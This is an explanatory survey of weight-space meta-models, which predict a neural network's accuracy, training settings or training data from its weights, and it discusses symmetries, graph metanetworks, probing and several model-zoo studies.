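# Weight-space meta-models: predicting a neural network's properties from its weights

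## How a network's weights become data for another model

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs, and training adjusts those weights until the outputs are good enough. The trained weights are hard to interpret because even a toy image classifier has several thousand of them, and no single weight means much by itself. To build a weight-space meta-model, researchers train many networks, record some property of each, and then train another model to predict that property from the weights.

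The approach took shape in two 2020 studies. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) inferred a network's training settings from its weights, and *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) predicted its accuracy. The field is now called weight-space learning, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts both studies among its early works. The approach is appealing partly because public repositories hold millions of trained networks, often with little documentation, and the data needed to test them may be unavailable.

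The *base network* is the trained network under examination. Its *weights* are all the numbers it learned, including biases, which are constants that units add to their inputs. A *hyperparameter* is a choice made before training, such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) or the learning rate (which sets the size of the adjustments). Eilertsen and colleagues also count the dataset and the architecture as hyperparameters. A *model zoo* is a collection of trained networks with recorded properties. A *meta-model*, called a metanetwork in much of the literature, takes a base network's weights as input and predicts one of those properties. A meta-model that predicts a category is a *meta-classifier*.

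### The formal setting

Let S be a training set, λ the hyperparameters and r a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order in which examples arrive. Training is then a procedure A that returns a weight vector:

W = A(S, λ, r)

Unterthiner and colleagues use nearly this notation but leave the seed implicit. Whoever builds the zoo runs the procedure K times under different hyperparameters and records a property y of each resulting network, which gives K pairs (W, y). Fitting the meta-model F means adjusting its own parameters until F(W) is close to y for the networks in one part of the zoo. The remaining networks are the test set.

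Two networks that share every hyperparameter and differ only in seed tend to perform almost identically. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a meta-model can do well on the second without having learned anything general. Unterthiner and colleagues therefore trained only one network per configuration. They also evaluated the meta-model F only on weights that training can produce, which are a tiny part of all possible weight vectors. A good score therefore depends on the population of networks as well as the meta-model.

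Accuracy suits this setup because it is a function of the weights once the distribution of images and labels is fixed. The weights determine the network's answer to every image, and therefore the fraction of answers that are correct. Nobody can write this function down, because the distribution is unknown, but F can approximate it. A different distribution would give a different function.

Eilertsen and colleagues describe their meta-classifiers as learning the inverse mapping from weights to hyperparameters. An exact inverse need not exist, because different hyperparameters can produce the same weights. For example, an optimizer with momentum carries part of each step over into the next, but with momentum set to zero it makes exactly the same steps as plain gradient descent, so the two settings yield identical weights. A meta-classifier can therefore only estimate which settings are likely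 given W, and the estimate depends on how often each setting occurs in the zoo.

Unterthiner and colleagues concede that running a network on held-out images would be a very strong baseline for predicting its accuracy. They ignored this baseline because accuracy was an indirect goal for them. They hoped to learn something about training from the structure of the weights.

### One function, many weight vectors

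A small network with one input, two hidden units and one output shows why that structure is awkward to work with. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, adds its bias, and replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU rule). The network then multiplies each unit's result by its outgoing weight and adds the two products to get the output. Suppose the incoming weights are (2, −1), the biases are (0, 1) and the outgoing weights are (3, 5). At input 0.5, the first unit computes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1 and the second computes −1 × 0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the output is 3 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 5.5.

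The table compares this network with three altered versions. Distance is the straight-line distance between the weight vectors. *Layer statistics* are summary numbers, such as mean, variance and percentiles, computed separately for each layer's weights and biases.

| Version | Incoming | Biases | Outgoing | Output at 0.5 | Distance | Layer statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1) | (0, 1) | (3, 5) | 5.5 | 0 | – |
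| Whole units reordered | (−1, 2) | (1, 0) | (5, 3) | 5.5 | √28 ≈ 5.3 | same |
| Unit 1 rescaled | (4, −1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 5) | 5.5 | 2.5 | different |
| Only incoming weights and biases reordered | (−1, 2) | (1, 0) | (3, 5) | 6.5 | √20 ≈ 4.5 | same |

Reordering whole units, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, a property called *permutation symmetry*. The rescaled version doubles unit 1's incoming weight and bias and halves its outgoing weight, which also leaves the function unchanged. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) calls this *scale symmetry* and notes that the permitted factors depend on the activation function; for ReLU, any positive factor works. The network in the last row is troublesome because it computes a different function, yet it lies closer to the original than the reordered network does, and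 its layer statistics match the original's exactly.

So distance between weight vectors is a poor guide to whether two networks do the same thing. Eilertsen and colleagues similarly warn that two networks trained with the same hyperparameters may lie further apart than two trained with different ones. The number of equivalent orderings also grows quickly with network size. Each network in Unterthiner and colleagues' zoo has only 4,970 weights, but its three layers of 16 filters can each be reordered independently, which gives (16!)³, or roughly 10⁴⁰, equivalent versions of the same network.

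Whether a meta-model should ignore these differences depends on the property. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, separate properties of the function, such as accuracy, from properties of the particular weights, such as their overall size. Hyperparameters may affect the second kind. For example, a penalty on large weights may change their size in ways that a meta-model that ignores rescaling could miss. Ignoring the order of units within a hidden layer is safer because, when every network starts from its own random weights, no position in the layer is special and the order carries no information about the hyperparameters.

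### Statistics, reordered copies and graphs

Layer statistics take the least computation of the methods that ignore order. Unterthiner and colleagues computed seven statistics (mean, variance, minimum, maximum and the three quartiles) for the weights and the same seven for the biases in each of four layers, which makes 56 numbers per network. But these numbers leave out too much, because they don't record which incoming weight belongs with which outgoing weight. The method in the last row of the table keeps that information.

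Another option is to keep the raw weight vector and train the meta-model on reordered copies of each network, all with the same label, in the hope that it learns to ignore order. That is a lot to learn from examples when there are 10⁴⁰ orderings. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, compared this option with others on 4,000 small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Half had been fine-tuned, or trained further on new text, with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. The meta-models had to identify the fine-tuned networks. The study measured this by AUROC, here the chance that a meta-model scores a random fine-tuned network above a random untouched one, so 0.5 is guessing. A meta-model on raw weights reached 0.62 without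 reordered copies and 0.59 with them, while a graph-based meta-model reached 0.956. On a companion task, marking which individual weights the fine-tuning had modified, reordered copies raised the raw-weight score from 0.56 to 0.78, and the graph-based meta-model reached 0.993.

A graph meta-model's output does not depend on the order in which a layer's units are listed. The model treats each unit as a node that carries its bias, and each weight as an edge between two nodes. It repeatedly updates each node's state using messages passed along its edges, with the same rule for every node, and then pools all the nodes. In the two-unit example, the first hidden node has an incoming weight of 2, a bias of 0 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the second has −1, 1 and 5. Reordering the nodes leaves these two triples unchanged. The scrambled network in the table's last row has different triples, (−1,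 1, 3) and (2, 0, 5), so a graph meta-model can distinguish it from the original network, while layer statistics cannot.

Other designs use layers that are also insensitive to the order of units but are made for one fixed architecture. Dayan and colleagues prove that the main permutation-respecting designs can all approximate the same mappings, with one exception that disappears when no two units in a layer share a bias. The choice among them presumably depends on compute, flexibility and ease of training.

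Transformers have further symmetries. Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information across positions in a text, uses two of its weight matrices only through their product. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse doesn't change the product. Wolanowsky and colleagues built graphs that account for this symmetry. However, their list of symmetries omits some rescalings, and their largest networks have only about five million weights.

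In a March 2026 survey, Han and colleagues described building meta-models that handle diverse architectures while respecting permutation symmetry as a largely unsolved goal. Later work in 2026 has made progress. In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) wrote a program that derives the permutation symmetries from a network's code and groups together the parts that must move together. It represents a transformer with 85 million weights as 301 groups instead of about 84,000 separate units. On 1,200 transformers of 100 architectures, their meta-model beat the baselines at ranking networks within architectures it had not seen. Ma and colleagues trained meta-models on narrow networks and applied them to networks up to 42 times wider. The meta-models maintained their performance when the base networks were trained using a particular rule for scaling starting weights and learning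 rates with width, but performed less well under the usual default.

Shared ancestry sometimes removes much of the difficulty. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) trained two sets of 500 image classifiers, each network on 25 of 50 possible classes. The networks in one set all started from the same briefly trained ancestor, while those in the other each had their own random start. A linear meta-model trained to predict a network's classes from its weights scored 0.844 on the first set and 0.502, about chance, on the second. Shared starting weights probably help because corresponding units then stay in roughly the same positions across networks. Shared ancestry is also common, since many public networks descend from a few well-known ones.

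### Probing

Probing avoids the weight vector altogether. In the version that Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, describe, the meta-model runs the base network f on k chosen inputs, the probes p₁ to pₖ, and a classifier C makes its prediction from the responses:

prediction = C(f(p₁), …, f(pₖ))

Training adjusts the probes along with C. Reordering or rescaling hidden units makes no difference, because neither changes f. (Interpretability researchers also speak of "probing classifiers", which predict something about an input from a network's internal activity. Here the probe is itself an input, and the prediction concerns the network.)

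Kahana and colleagues compare reading a network's weights to static analysis, which inspects a program's code, and probing the network to dynamic analysis, which runs the program. By that comparison, probing a whole network is a kind of testing. The meta-model receives none of the weights, so someone who could only send the network inputs and collect its outputs could make the same prediction.

In one popular benchmark, each base network stores one image of a handwritten digit. The network takes the coordinates of a point and returns the brightness there, and the meta-model must name the digit. In Kahana and colleagues' comparison, layer statistics gave 40% accuracy, a graph meta-model without probes 92%, and their own probing method 98% with 128 probes. Each probe here is a pair of coordinates, so the probing method samples the image's brightness at 128 points. This is a sensible way to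 recognise a digit, but it reveals very little about how the weights store one. Random points and synthetic images worked about as well as probes learned in the conventional way.

Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that for networks with q weights and analytic activation functions (a class of smooth functions), almost any 2q + 1 probes can distinguish every pair of different functions. For a network with six weights, that means 13 probes. No finite number is enough for ReLU networks, because three hidden units can produce a narrow bump that fits between neighbouring probes and leaves every response unchanged. A *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that a network shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, could lie in such a gap. Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*,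 point out that two networks computing the same function by different algorithms look identical to a probing meta-model, however many probes it uses. This does not affect predictions of accuracy, but it means that probing cannot show which algorithm a network uses.

Probes can also be used inside the network. Sarangi and colleagues record the activity of every layer as a probe passes through. Each layer's recorded inputs and outputs give linear equations for its weights. For fully connected networks with suitable activation functions, one more probe than the number of units in the widest layer is enough to recover the weights, barring rare exceptions. Horwitz and colleagues instead multiply a single layer's weight matrix by learned vectors, which need not resemble anything the layer receives in normal use. With enough vectors, the linear form of this method can express exactly what a linear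 classifier on the layer's raw weights can, so the method is much closer to reading the weights than to testing the network.

Probing a layer with only a few vectors can fail to distinguish different weight matrices. *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) shows that two matrices give identical responses if every probe vector multiplies their difference to zero, and it adds measurements of how similar a layer's units are to one another. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) probes how far a layer's weights have moved from a reference point shared by all descendants of the same ancestor. When predicting which classes a network's training data contained, where chance is about 50%, this raised accuracy from 91.1% to 97.3% for one family of image classifiers, but only from 77.9% to 79.1% for another. Using layer statistics gave 65.8% and 50.5% for the same two families.

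### What an interpreter may want

Someone trying to understand a network can use a correct prediction for several purposes, and evidence that it serves one may be useless for showing that it serves another.

The least demanding output of a meta-model is a label, such as which optimizer trained the network or that its accuracy is about 80%. Accurate predictions on unseen networks are enough to validate the labels, but a label can be correct without explaining how the network works.

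An interpreter may also want to know which weights carry the evidence for the label. Eilertsen and colleagues search for them with local meta-classifiers, which receive only a short run of consecutive weights, while Wolanowsky and colleagues use a graph that marks individual weights. The weights that carry traces of training are not necessarily the ones that matter most to the network's task.

A description of a network's behaviour states which output each input produces. For the two-unit network, this description can be complete. The output falls by 5 per unit of input until the input reaches 0, where the output is 5. It then rises by 1 per unit until the input reaches 1, and by 6 per unit after that. Anyone can check this by running the network.

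The hardest thing to get is an explanation of the computation, which describes how the network's parts produce its behaviour. In the example, the first hidden unit is active only for inputs above 0 and contributes a slope of 6, while the second is active only for inputs below 1 and contributes a slope of −5. Between 0 and 1 both are active and their slopes almost cancel, so the output rises slowly. Such an explanation also lets us predict the effect of changing the network. Removing the second unit, for instance, lowers the output at 0.5 from 5.5 to 3.

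## Inferring how, and on what data, a network was trained

Eilertsen and colleagues' zoo consists of small convolutional networks. These slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and pass the results to fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Each network learned to sort images from one of five datasets into ten classes: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) or one of two collections of animal and vehicle photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10).

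The researchers chose each network's dataset and other settings at random. These settings included the optimizer, the activation function, the learning rate, the batch size (the number of images used in each training step), the initialization (the rule that sets the starting weights) and whether to use augmentation (random distortion of the training images). The architecture also varied among 13,000 of the networks, which had from about 20,000 to 390,000 weights. Another 3,000 shared a single architecture with 92,868 weights. The researchers saved every network at 20 points during training, producing 320,000 snapshots.

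Many runs failed, so the test accuracies on each dataset formed two clusters, one of networks that had learned the task and one of networks that had learned little or nothing. The researchers set a threshold between the clusters, such as 80% for MNIST and 25% for CIFAR-10, and discarded every network below it. This left the varied set with 8,035 networks for training meta-classifiers and 2,448 for testing them, and the fixed-architecture set with 1,758 for training and 880 for testing.

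### What the meta-classifiers could predict

The simpler meta-classifiers were support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two categories. Eilertsen and colleagues gave them eight statistics (the mean, the variance, the skewness and five percentiles), computed once for the weights and again for what they called the "weight gradients". In machine learning, a gradient is usually the quantity an optimizer uses to decide how to change a weight. Here it is the difference between one weight and the next in the flattened list, as *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) explains. For example, a flat stretch of filter such as (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) has differences of 0 and 0, while (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which would respond to an edge in the image, has differences of 0.5 and 0.5. The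 weights and their differences together give 16 statistics for a whole network, or 480 if the statistics are computed separately for each layer and each type of weight.

The more elaborate meta-classifier was itself a convolutional network that slid its filters along the one-dimensional list of weights. It had about 11 million weights of its own, more than 100 times as many as the networks it examined. Its design did not account for permutation symmetry.

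On whole networks of the fixed architecture, the researchers tested six settings: dataset, optimizer, activation function, initialization, augmentation and batch size. The deep meta-classifier predicted all of them fairly accurately except batch size. More surprisingly, a linear support vector machine with the 480 layer-by-layer statistics came close to it, especially on dataset, optimizer and activation function. For those settings, then, much of the evidence is in how the values in each layer are distributed, and a meta-classifier can use it without working out how the units connect. (Logistic regression, another linear method, did no better than guessing on the statistics that the researchers gave it. Since a linear boundary clearly can work, this probably reflects some detail of the fitting.)

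In a harder version of the task, the researchers gave local meta-classifiers only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, from a random position in a network of unknown architecture. A support vector machine no longer had information about which layer its statistics came from, and it did much worse than the deep meta-classifier on most settings. The deep meta-classifier still performed well, although it also had more networks to train on. Its accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of weights it received, and fastest for the activation function, whose traces seem more spread out than the dataset's.

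Simple methods work much better when they keep track of depth. In the 2024 paper, Eilertsen and colleagues cut each network's list of weights into 32 consecutive pieces and made a 32-bin histogram of each, which requires no information about the architecture. Linear support vector machines predicted settings clearly better from these 1,024 numbers than from the 16 whole-network statistics or from a resampled version of the raw weights.

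### Where the traces lie

A linear support vector machine multiplies each statistic by a coefficient, and Eilertsen and colleagues took a large coefficient as a sign that the statistic was informative.

| Setting | Options | Chance | Statistics with the largest coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 5 | 20% | Differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer's filters |
| Optimizer | 3 | 33% | Biases of the convolutional layers |
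| Activation function | 4 | 25% | Running averages kept by batch normalization in the fully connected layers |
| Initialization | 4 | 25% | No particular layer or type of weight |

The result for the dataset makes sense because first-layer filters respond to simple features such as edges, and pen strokes have different edges from photographs. Local meta-classifiers also identified the dataset more accurately from convolutional layers than from fully connected ones. The explanation based on edges is slightly weaker, though, because flattening a filter into a list can separate weights that were adjacent in the image plane.

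Batch normalization explains the activation function result, and perhaps the optimizer result too. Every network in the zoo used this technique, which rescales each unit's values by subtracting their average over the current batch of images and dividing by their spread. It also keeps running averages for use after training. These averages depend on the previous layer's outputs, whose range varies with the activation function (a sigmoid unit's output is always between 0 and 1, for example), so they are almost a direct record of which function was used.

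The biases in these convolutional layers are more surprising, because they should have almost no effect on what the network computes. Each bias adds the same amount for every image, and batch normalization removes it by subtracting the average. Its gradient should therefore be zero apart from rounding error. Momentum, one of the three optimizers, takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so it would leave such a bias near its starting value, which was zero in every network. Adam and RMSprop, the other two, divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which can turn rounding errors into substantial changes in the bias. This may explain why the biases hold the most convenient trace of the optimizer.

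In a preliminary experiment on about 4,000 networks with less varied settings, Eilertsen and colleagues deleted all the biases and batch-normalization numbers from the input to their local deep meta-classifiers, and performance barely changed. The filters and fully connected weights must therefore carry most of the information that the deleted numbers do. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that most of the optimizer's effect is in the biases. The safer reading is that a linear classifier finds that effect most easily in the biases.

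Initialization left traces throughout the network. Across snapshots taken during training, local meta-classifiers got worse at recognising the initialization, fastest in the first few layers and the last one or two. Eilertsen and colleagues infer that these layers, which adapt directly to the images and the labels, move away from their starting values sooner than the layers in between. The initialization was still easy to detect after training finished. Choices about one layer also leave traces in others. For example, the fully connected weights alone gave some indication of the size of the convolutional filters.

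### Whether the settings caused the traces

Because the researchers assigned settings at random, any systematic difference between the weights of networks trained with Adam and those trained with momentum must be due to the optimizer. Few studies of public networks can support this conclusion, since people who choose the same optimizer also tend to make other choices in common. The effect can still be indirect. Training stopped when accuracy on held-out images stopped improving, so an optimizer might affect the weights merely by making training last longer.

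Removing the failed runs weakens the argument, because failure depends on the settings. Networks with a constant initialization often failed, but less often with Adam or RMSprop than with momentum. Initialization and optimizer are therefore no longer independent among the remaining networks, and a meta-classifier can predict one from traces of the other.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose we train 100 networks with each combination of two initializations and two optimizers. All the networks with the good initialization survive, but with the bad one, 80 survive under Adam and 20 under momentum. Eilertsen and colleagues balanced the categories for their deep meta-classifiers, so suppose we also discard Adam networks at random until 120 remain for each optimizer. About 53 of the Adam networks then have the bad initialization, compared with 20 of the momentum networks.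 A meta-classifier that recognises only the initialization can name the right optimizer 64% of the time, by answering "Adam" when the initialization is bad and "momentum" when it is good.

In the real fixed-architecture set, the filter removed only 12% of the training networks. Removing so few probably can't explain high accuracy on five different settings, but it could easily distort a comparison of which setting leaves the stronger trace in the weights. Testing the optimizer meta-classifier separately within each initialization could reveal such a distortion.

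The coefficients are weaker evidence than the predictions. Suppose statistic A is a real trace of the optimizer plus some noise, and statistic B is the same noise alone. The best linear rule is A − B, since subtracting B cancels the noise, so B gets as large a coefficient as A even though the optimizer has no effect on it. Brain-imaging researchers run into this problem when they use linear classifiers to find which connections matter. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* describes a standard correction, which multiplies the coefficients by the covariance matrix of the inputs. If the trace and the noise are independent and each has variance 1, the correction gives

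(2 1; 1 1) × (1, −1) = (1, 0)

and B correctly drops out. With randomly assigned settings there is an even simpler check, which is to compare the biases of networks trained with different optimizers directly.

### Finer detail about the training data

Later studies predict finer details of the training data than whether it contained digits or photographs. Shin and colleagues, for example, predict the individual classes in a network's training data after subtracting its ancestor's weights. For one family of image classifiers, this gave 96.8% accuracy, while subtracting a random matrix of the same overall size gave 91.2%, about the same as subtracting nothing. So the useful information is in how far, and in which direction, fine-tuning moved the weights. Ancestry itself is very easy to recover, as a standard clustering method, given no labels, sorted 2,988 networks of the same architecture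 into their three families without error.

*WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions in which different datasets made up a language model's fine-tuning data. It constructs an artificial path from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones and measures how well the steps along the path match the footprint of each candidate dataset. The best version's estimates were off by an average of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small, both small and fairly old models. These errors are about a third lower than those of the strongest alternative. The artificial paths worked better than snapshots from the real training run, possibly because real training is noisier. The method needs the original weights and a list of candidate datasets, so it suits an auditor who already has a good idea of which datasets may have been used.

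### Function or statistics

A meta-classifier that correctly identifies a network's training set may be detecting what the network does, or only the kind of weight values that such training tends to produce. Networks with similar distributions of weights can behave very differently. In the 2024 paper by Eilertsen and colleagues, two networks trained on MNIST had similar histograms, but one classified 99.0% of test digits correctly and the other 19.6%.

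In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) tested whether a meta-model could identify, from a network's weights, which class of image the network had been retrained to pick out. The base networks were 60,000 copies of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 1.2 million weights that had already learned to recognise the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Atkinson replaced the last 400,000 or so weights in each copy with random values, then retrained only those weights to distinguish one ImageNet class from the other 999. Because all the copies shared the same earlier layers, Atkinson hoped that the new weights would differ mainly in how they used those layers' features. The meta-model was a transformer with 400 million weights.

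At first, the correct class was among the meta-model's ten best guesses 47% of the time. This rose to 86.2% after Atkinson added up to 400 reordered copies of each original network. The top guess was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

The next test used base networks that had learned to recognise two classes at once, which the meta-model had never encountered. If it had learned to infer what a network detects, it should have ranked both classes highest. At least one was in the top two for 28.8% of these networks (chance is 0.4%), but both were in the top two for only 1.4%. Both were in the top 100 for 45.7%, against 1% by chance. Some of what the meta-model had learned carried over, though a person who understood the one-class networks would presumably find the two-class ones easy.

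In the last test on these networks, Atkinson scrambled them much as in the last row of the earlier two-unit table. This destroys the function each network computes but preserves its layer statistics, so accuracy should drop to chance if the meta-model relies on the function and stay the same if it relies only on layer statistics. Accuracy fell, and fell further as Atkinson scrambled more layers, but it was still far above chance with one layer scrambled. Atkinson concludes that the meta-model does something between the two.

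That seems right, but the test can't show where in between the answer lies. All the base networks share their earlier layers, so a weight that reads from those layers has the same meaning in every network. Scrambling the later units doesn't hide which features a network uses, and a meta-model could identify the class from that alone. This would be information about the mechanism, and more than a statistic. The fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the scrambled networks are unlike anything training produces, and meta-models may do badly on unfamiliar weights regardless of what they have learned to read.

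The approach also needs a lot of data. In a separate experiment, Atkinson trained tiny recurrent networks to recognise either any string of a's or only strings with an even number of a's. The meta-model needed more than 100,000 examples to tell the two kinds of network apart well.

### A reader with no training on weights

A general-purpose language model can attempt the same task without a model zoo. In November 2026, researchers reported that such models could name the game a small network plays. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text and asked which dataset each was trained on. Each network had about 125,000 weights. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks, and the prompt did not name the datasets or classes. The table gives the answers for one of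 the architectures.

| Network's training data | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, outputs reordered | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, weights shuffled within each array | 7.8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 97.8% | MNIST | 80% |
| Cats and dogs | 87.7% | CIFAKE (real and AI-generated images) | 30% |
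| Fast food | 54.7% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |

The most informative case is a CIFAR-10 network whose outputs Ahmed reordered. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changes only which output stands for which class. Claude found the group at its new position, so it was using the weights. But it then said that the groups matched the standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For example, it took automobile and truck for deer and horse. It still named the dataset correctly, so a correct name does little to prove that the classes were identified correctly.

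Claude was much better at arithmetic on individual layers. Given networks that had stopped after three training steps, it worked out the number of steps from batch normalization. The running variance starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so after three steps the starting value contributes 0.9³ = 0.729, and many of the stored variances were close to that. Claude also inferred that the KMNIST images were greyscale, although the prompt described the input as colour. If all three colour channels are identical, training changes their weights identically, so the differences between channels can't exceed the 0.385 that the usual initialization allows, and none of them did. The conclusion was correct, but it doesn't follow from this evidence, because the networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed under the limit.

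Claude's guesses about meaning relied on famous datasets. Ahmed trained another network on satellite images, where it reached 99.57% accuracy, and asked Claude to describe the images. Claude said, with 70% confidence, that they were animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed concludes that Claude combines local arithmetic with prior knowledge of public datasets and doesn't trace signals through the network. The answers are consistent with this, but Ahmed ran most configurations only once, on one language model, and didn't ask it to compute a network's output for a specific input. It may also be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights in a single reply without a calculator.

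In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) ran more trials on smaller networks, with 2,730 weights each, that classify recordings of brain activity. Three language models had to pick each network's task from six candidates, so chance was 17%. When Claude Opus 5.5 had both the weights and the electrode names, it was right in four of 18 runs (22%). The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had the best score, 33%, but it also scored 29% on control networks that had no task to find because their weights were random or their training labels had been shuffled. Claude usually recognised the dataset from the electrode layout and the sampling rate, then chose the task that the dataset is best known for.

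## Predicting accuracy without running the network

Unterthiner and colleagues tried to predict how well a network's training had worked, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues tried to predict how it was trained. Unterthiner's group built the Small CNN Zoo, a collection of almost 120,000 convolutional networks, about 30,000 for each of four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. All have the same 4,970-weight architecture, which ends in a fully connected layer. The group randomly chose the optimizer, learning rate, initialization, activation function, share of training images and several other settings. They trained each network for 86 passes through its data, even if it wasn't learning anything. Because the networks are so small, even the best reached only 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78% on SVHN.

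No configuration appears twice in the zoo, so no test network has a near-duplicate in the training set. In an earlier collection with three seeds per configuration, networks that differed only in seed generalized similarly. The gap between training and test accuracy had a variance of about 10⁻⁵ between seeds, compared with 10⁻³ across the whole collection.

For each dataset, the researchers trained three kinds of meta-model on 15,000 networks and tested them on the rest. The simplest takes a weighted sum of its inputs and squashes the result into the range 0 to 1. Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The third is an ordinary fully connected neural network. Boosted trees were usually the best or close to it, and the table gives the R² scores for boosted trees. R² is one minus the ratio of the meta-model's squared error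 to that of the best constant guess, so a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Input to the boosted trees | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 layer statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| The last layer's 170 weights | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| 7 statistics for the whole network | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
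| Hyperparameters, no weights | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

The 56 layer statistics summarise each layer's weights and biases separately. With these statistics, the neural network predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10 nearly as well as the trees (0.980), but the weighted sum reached only 0.727, so the relationship between the statistics and accuracy is far from linear.

R² measures errors relative to how much the accuracies vary, so a higher R² can come with larger errors. Judging by the squared errors in the paper's supplement, accuracies in the CIFAR-10 collection have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so an R² of 0.984 means a typical error of about 1.5 points. In the MNIST collection, the standard deviation is about 30 points, so an R² of 0.993 means a typical error of about 2.5 points.

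Hyperparameters alone predict accuracy surprisingly well. Weights carry traces of the hyperparameters used in training, so a meta-model might simply infer those hyperparameters and predict the accuracy they usually give. But on CIFAR-10, the typical error when predicting from hyperparameters is about 3 points, twice the error from layer statistics, so the weights seem to add some information. The paper reports no improvement from adding hyperparameters to raw weights, although its score on CIFAR-10 rises slightly, from 0.970 to 0.979.

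### Why 56 numbers beat 4,970

The statistics beat the weights, even though they can be calculated from the weights, because a meta-model given only the weights has to learn to calculate them. A decision tree tests one input at a time, such as whether a particular weight is above 0.1. To find the largest weight in the second layer, it would have to check all 2,304 of them. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that neither the trees nor the neural network had the capacity to sort weights in this way. They add that a meta-model can learn more from 15,000 examples when each has 56 numbers instead of 4,970.

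The ranking is reversed in the last layer, where the 170 raw weights gave 0.969 on CIFAR-10 and the 14 statistics gave 0.941. The paper calls this curious but doesn't explain it. A likely reason is that each output unit stands for a fixed class, so the bias for "frog" is in the same place in every network, and a meta-model can learn what its value implies. The order of units in the hidden layers is arbitrary, so statistics lose much less by ignoring it.

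### Failed runs

Many networks in the zoo learned nothing. On the three datasets with equally common classes, accuracies cluster around 10%, the accuracy of guessing. On SVHN they cluster around 19%, the share of the most common digit. Part of the high R² may therefore come from separating failed runs from successful ones. This is an inference, because neither the paper nor its supplement gives scores for the successful networks alone.

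Failed networks could account for much of a meta-model's R². Suppose, for illustration, that half the CIFAR-10 networks fail and score 10%, while the other half average 32% with a standard deviation of 6 points. The overall standard deviation is then about 12 points, as in the real collection. A meta-model that predicts 10% for the failures and 32% for the rest gets an R² of 0.87, although it can't tell a good network from a mediocre one. To reach 0.984, a meta-model would need an R² of about 0.88 among the successful networks alone, even if it predicted every failure perfectly.

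Kendall's τ, which measures how well the meta-model ranks networks, is harder to inflate. It is the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered incorrectly, so without ties the correct share is (1 + τ)/2. A meta-model that recognises failures but guesses the order among the failures and among the other networks can't get above 0.5, whatever the proportion of failures. (Exact ties among the failures could raise this limit to about 0.6 under the usual correction.) The boosted trees scored 0.92 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on SVHN, so they ordered between 92% and 97% of pairs correctly and must have learned more than which runs failed.

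*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for the more accurate networks, though for small transformers trained on MNIST or news articles rather than for the Small CNN Zoo. With layer statistics as input, τ was 0.881 across all the MNIST transformers and 0.856 among those with at least 80% accuracy. For the news transformers, it fell from 0.841 to 0.812. Layer statistics can thus rank networks that all work fairly well. But most networks in these two collections were accurate, so the small drops don't show how much failed networks contribute to the score in the Small CNN Zoo.

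### The search for a simple rule

Since so few numbers are enough to predict accuracy, the prediction might follow a rule that a person could understand. Unterthiner and colleagues looked for one by measuring how often the trees use each input (feature importance), fitting a linear method that discards unhelpful inputs, and testing one input at a time. None gave a clear and consistent signal.

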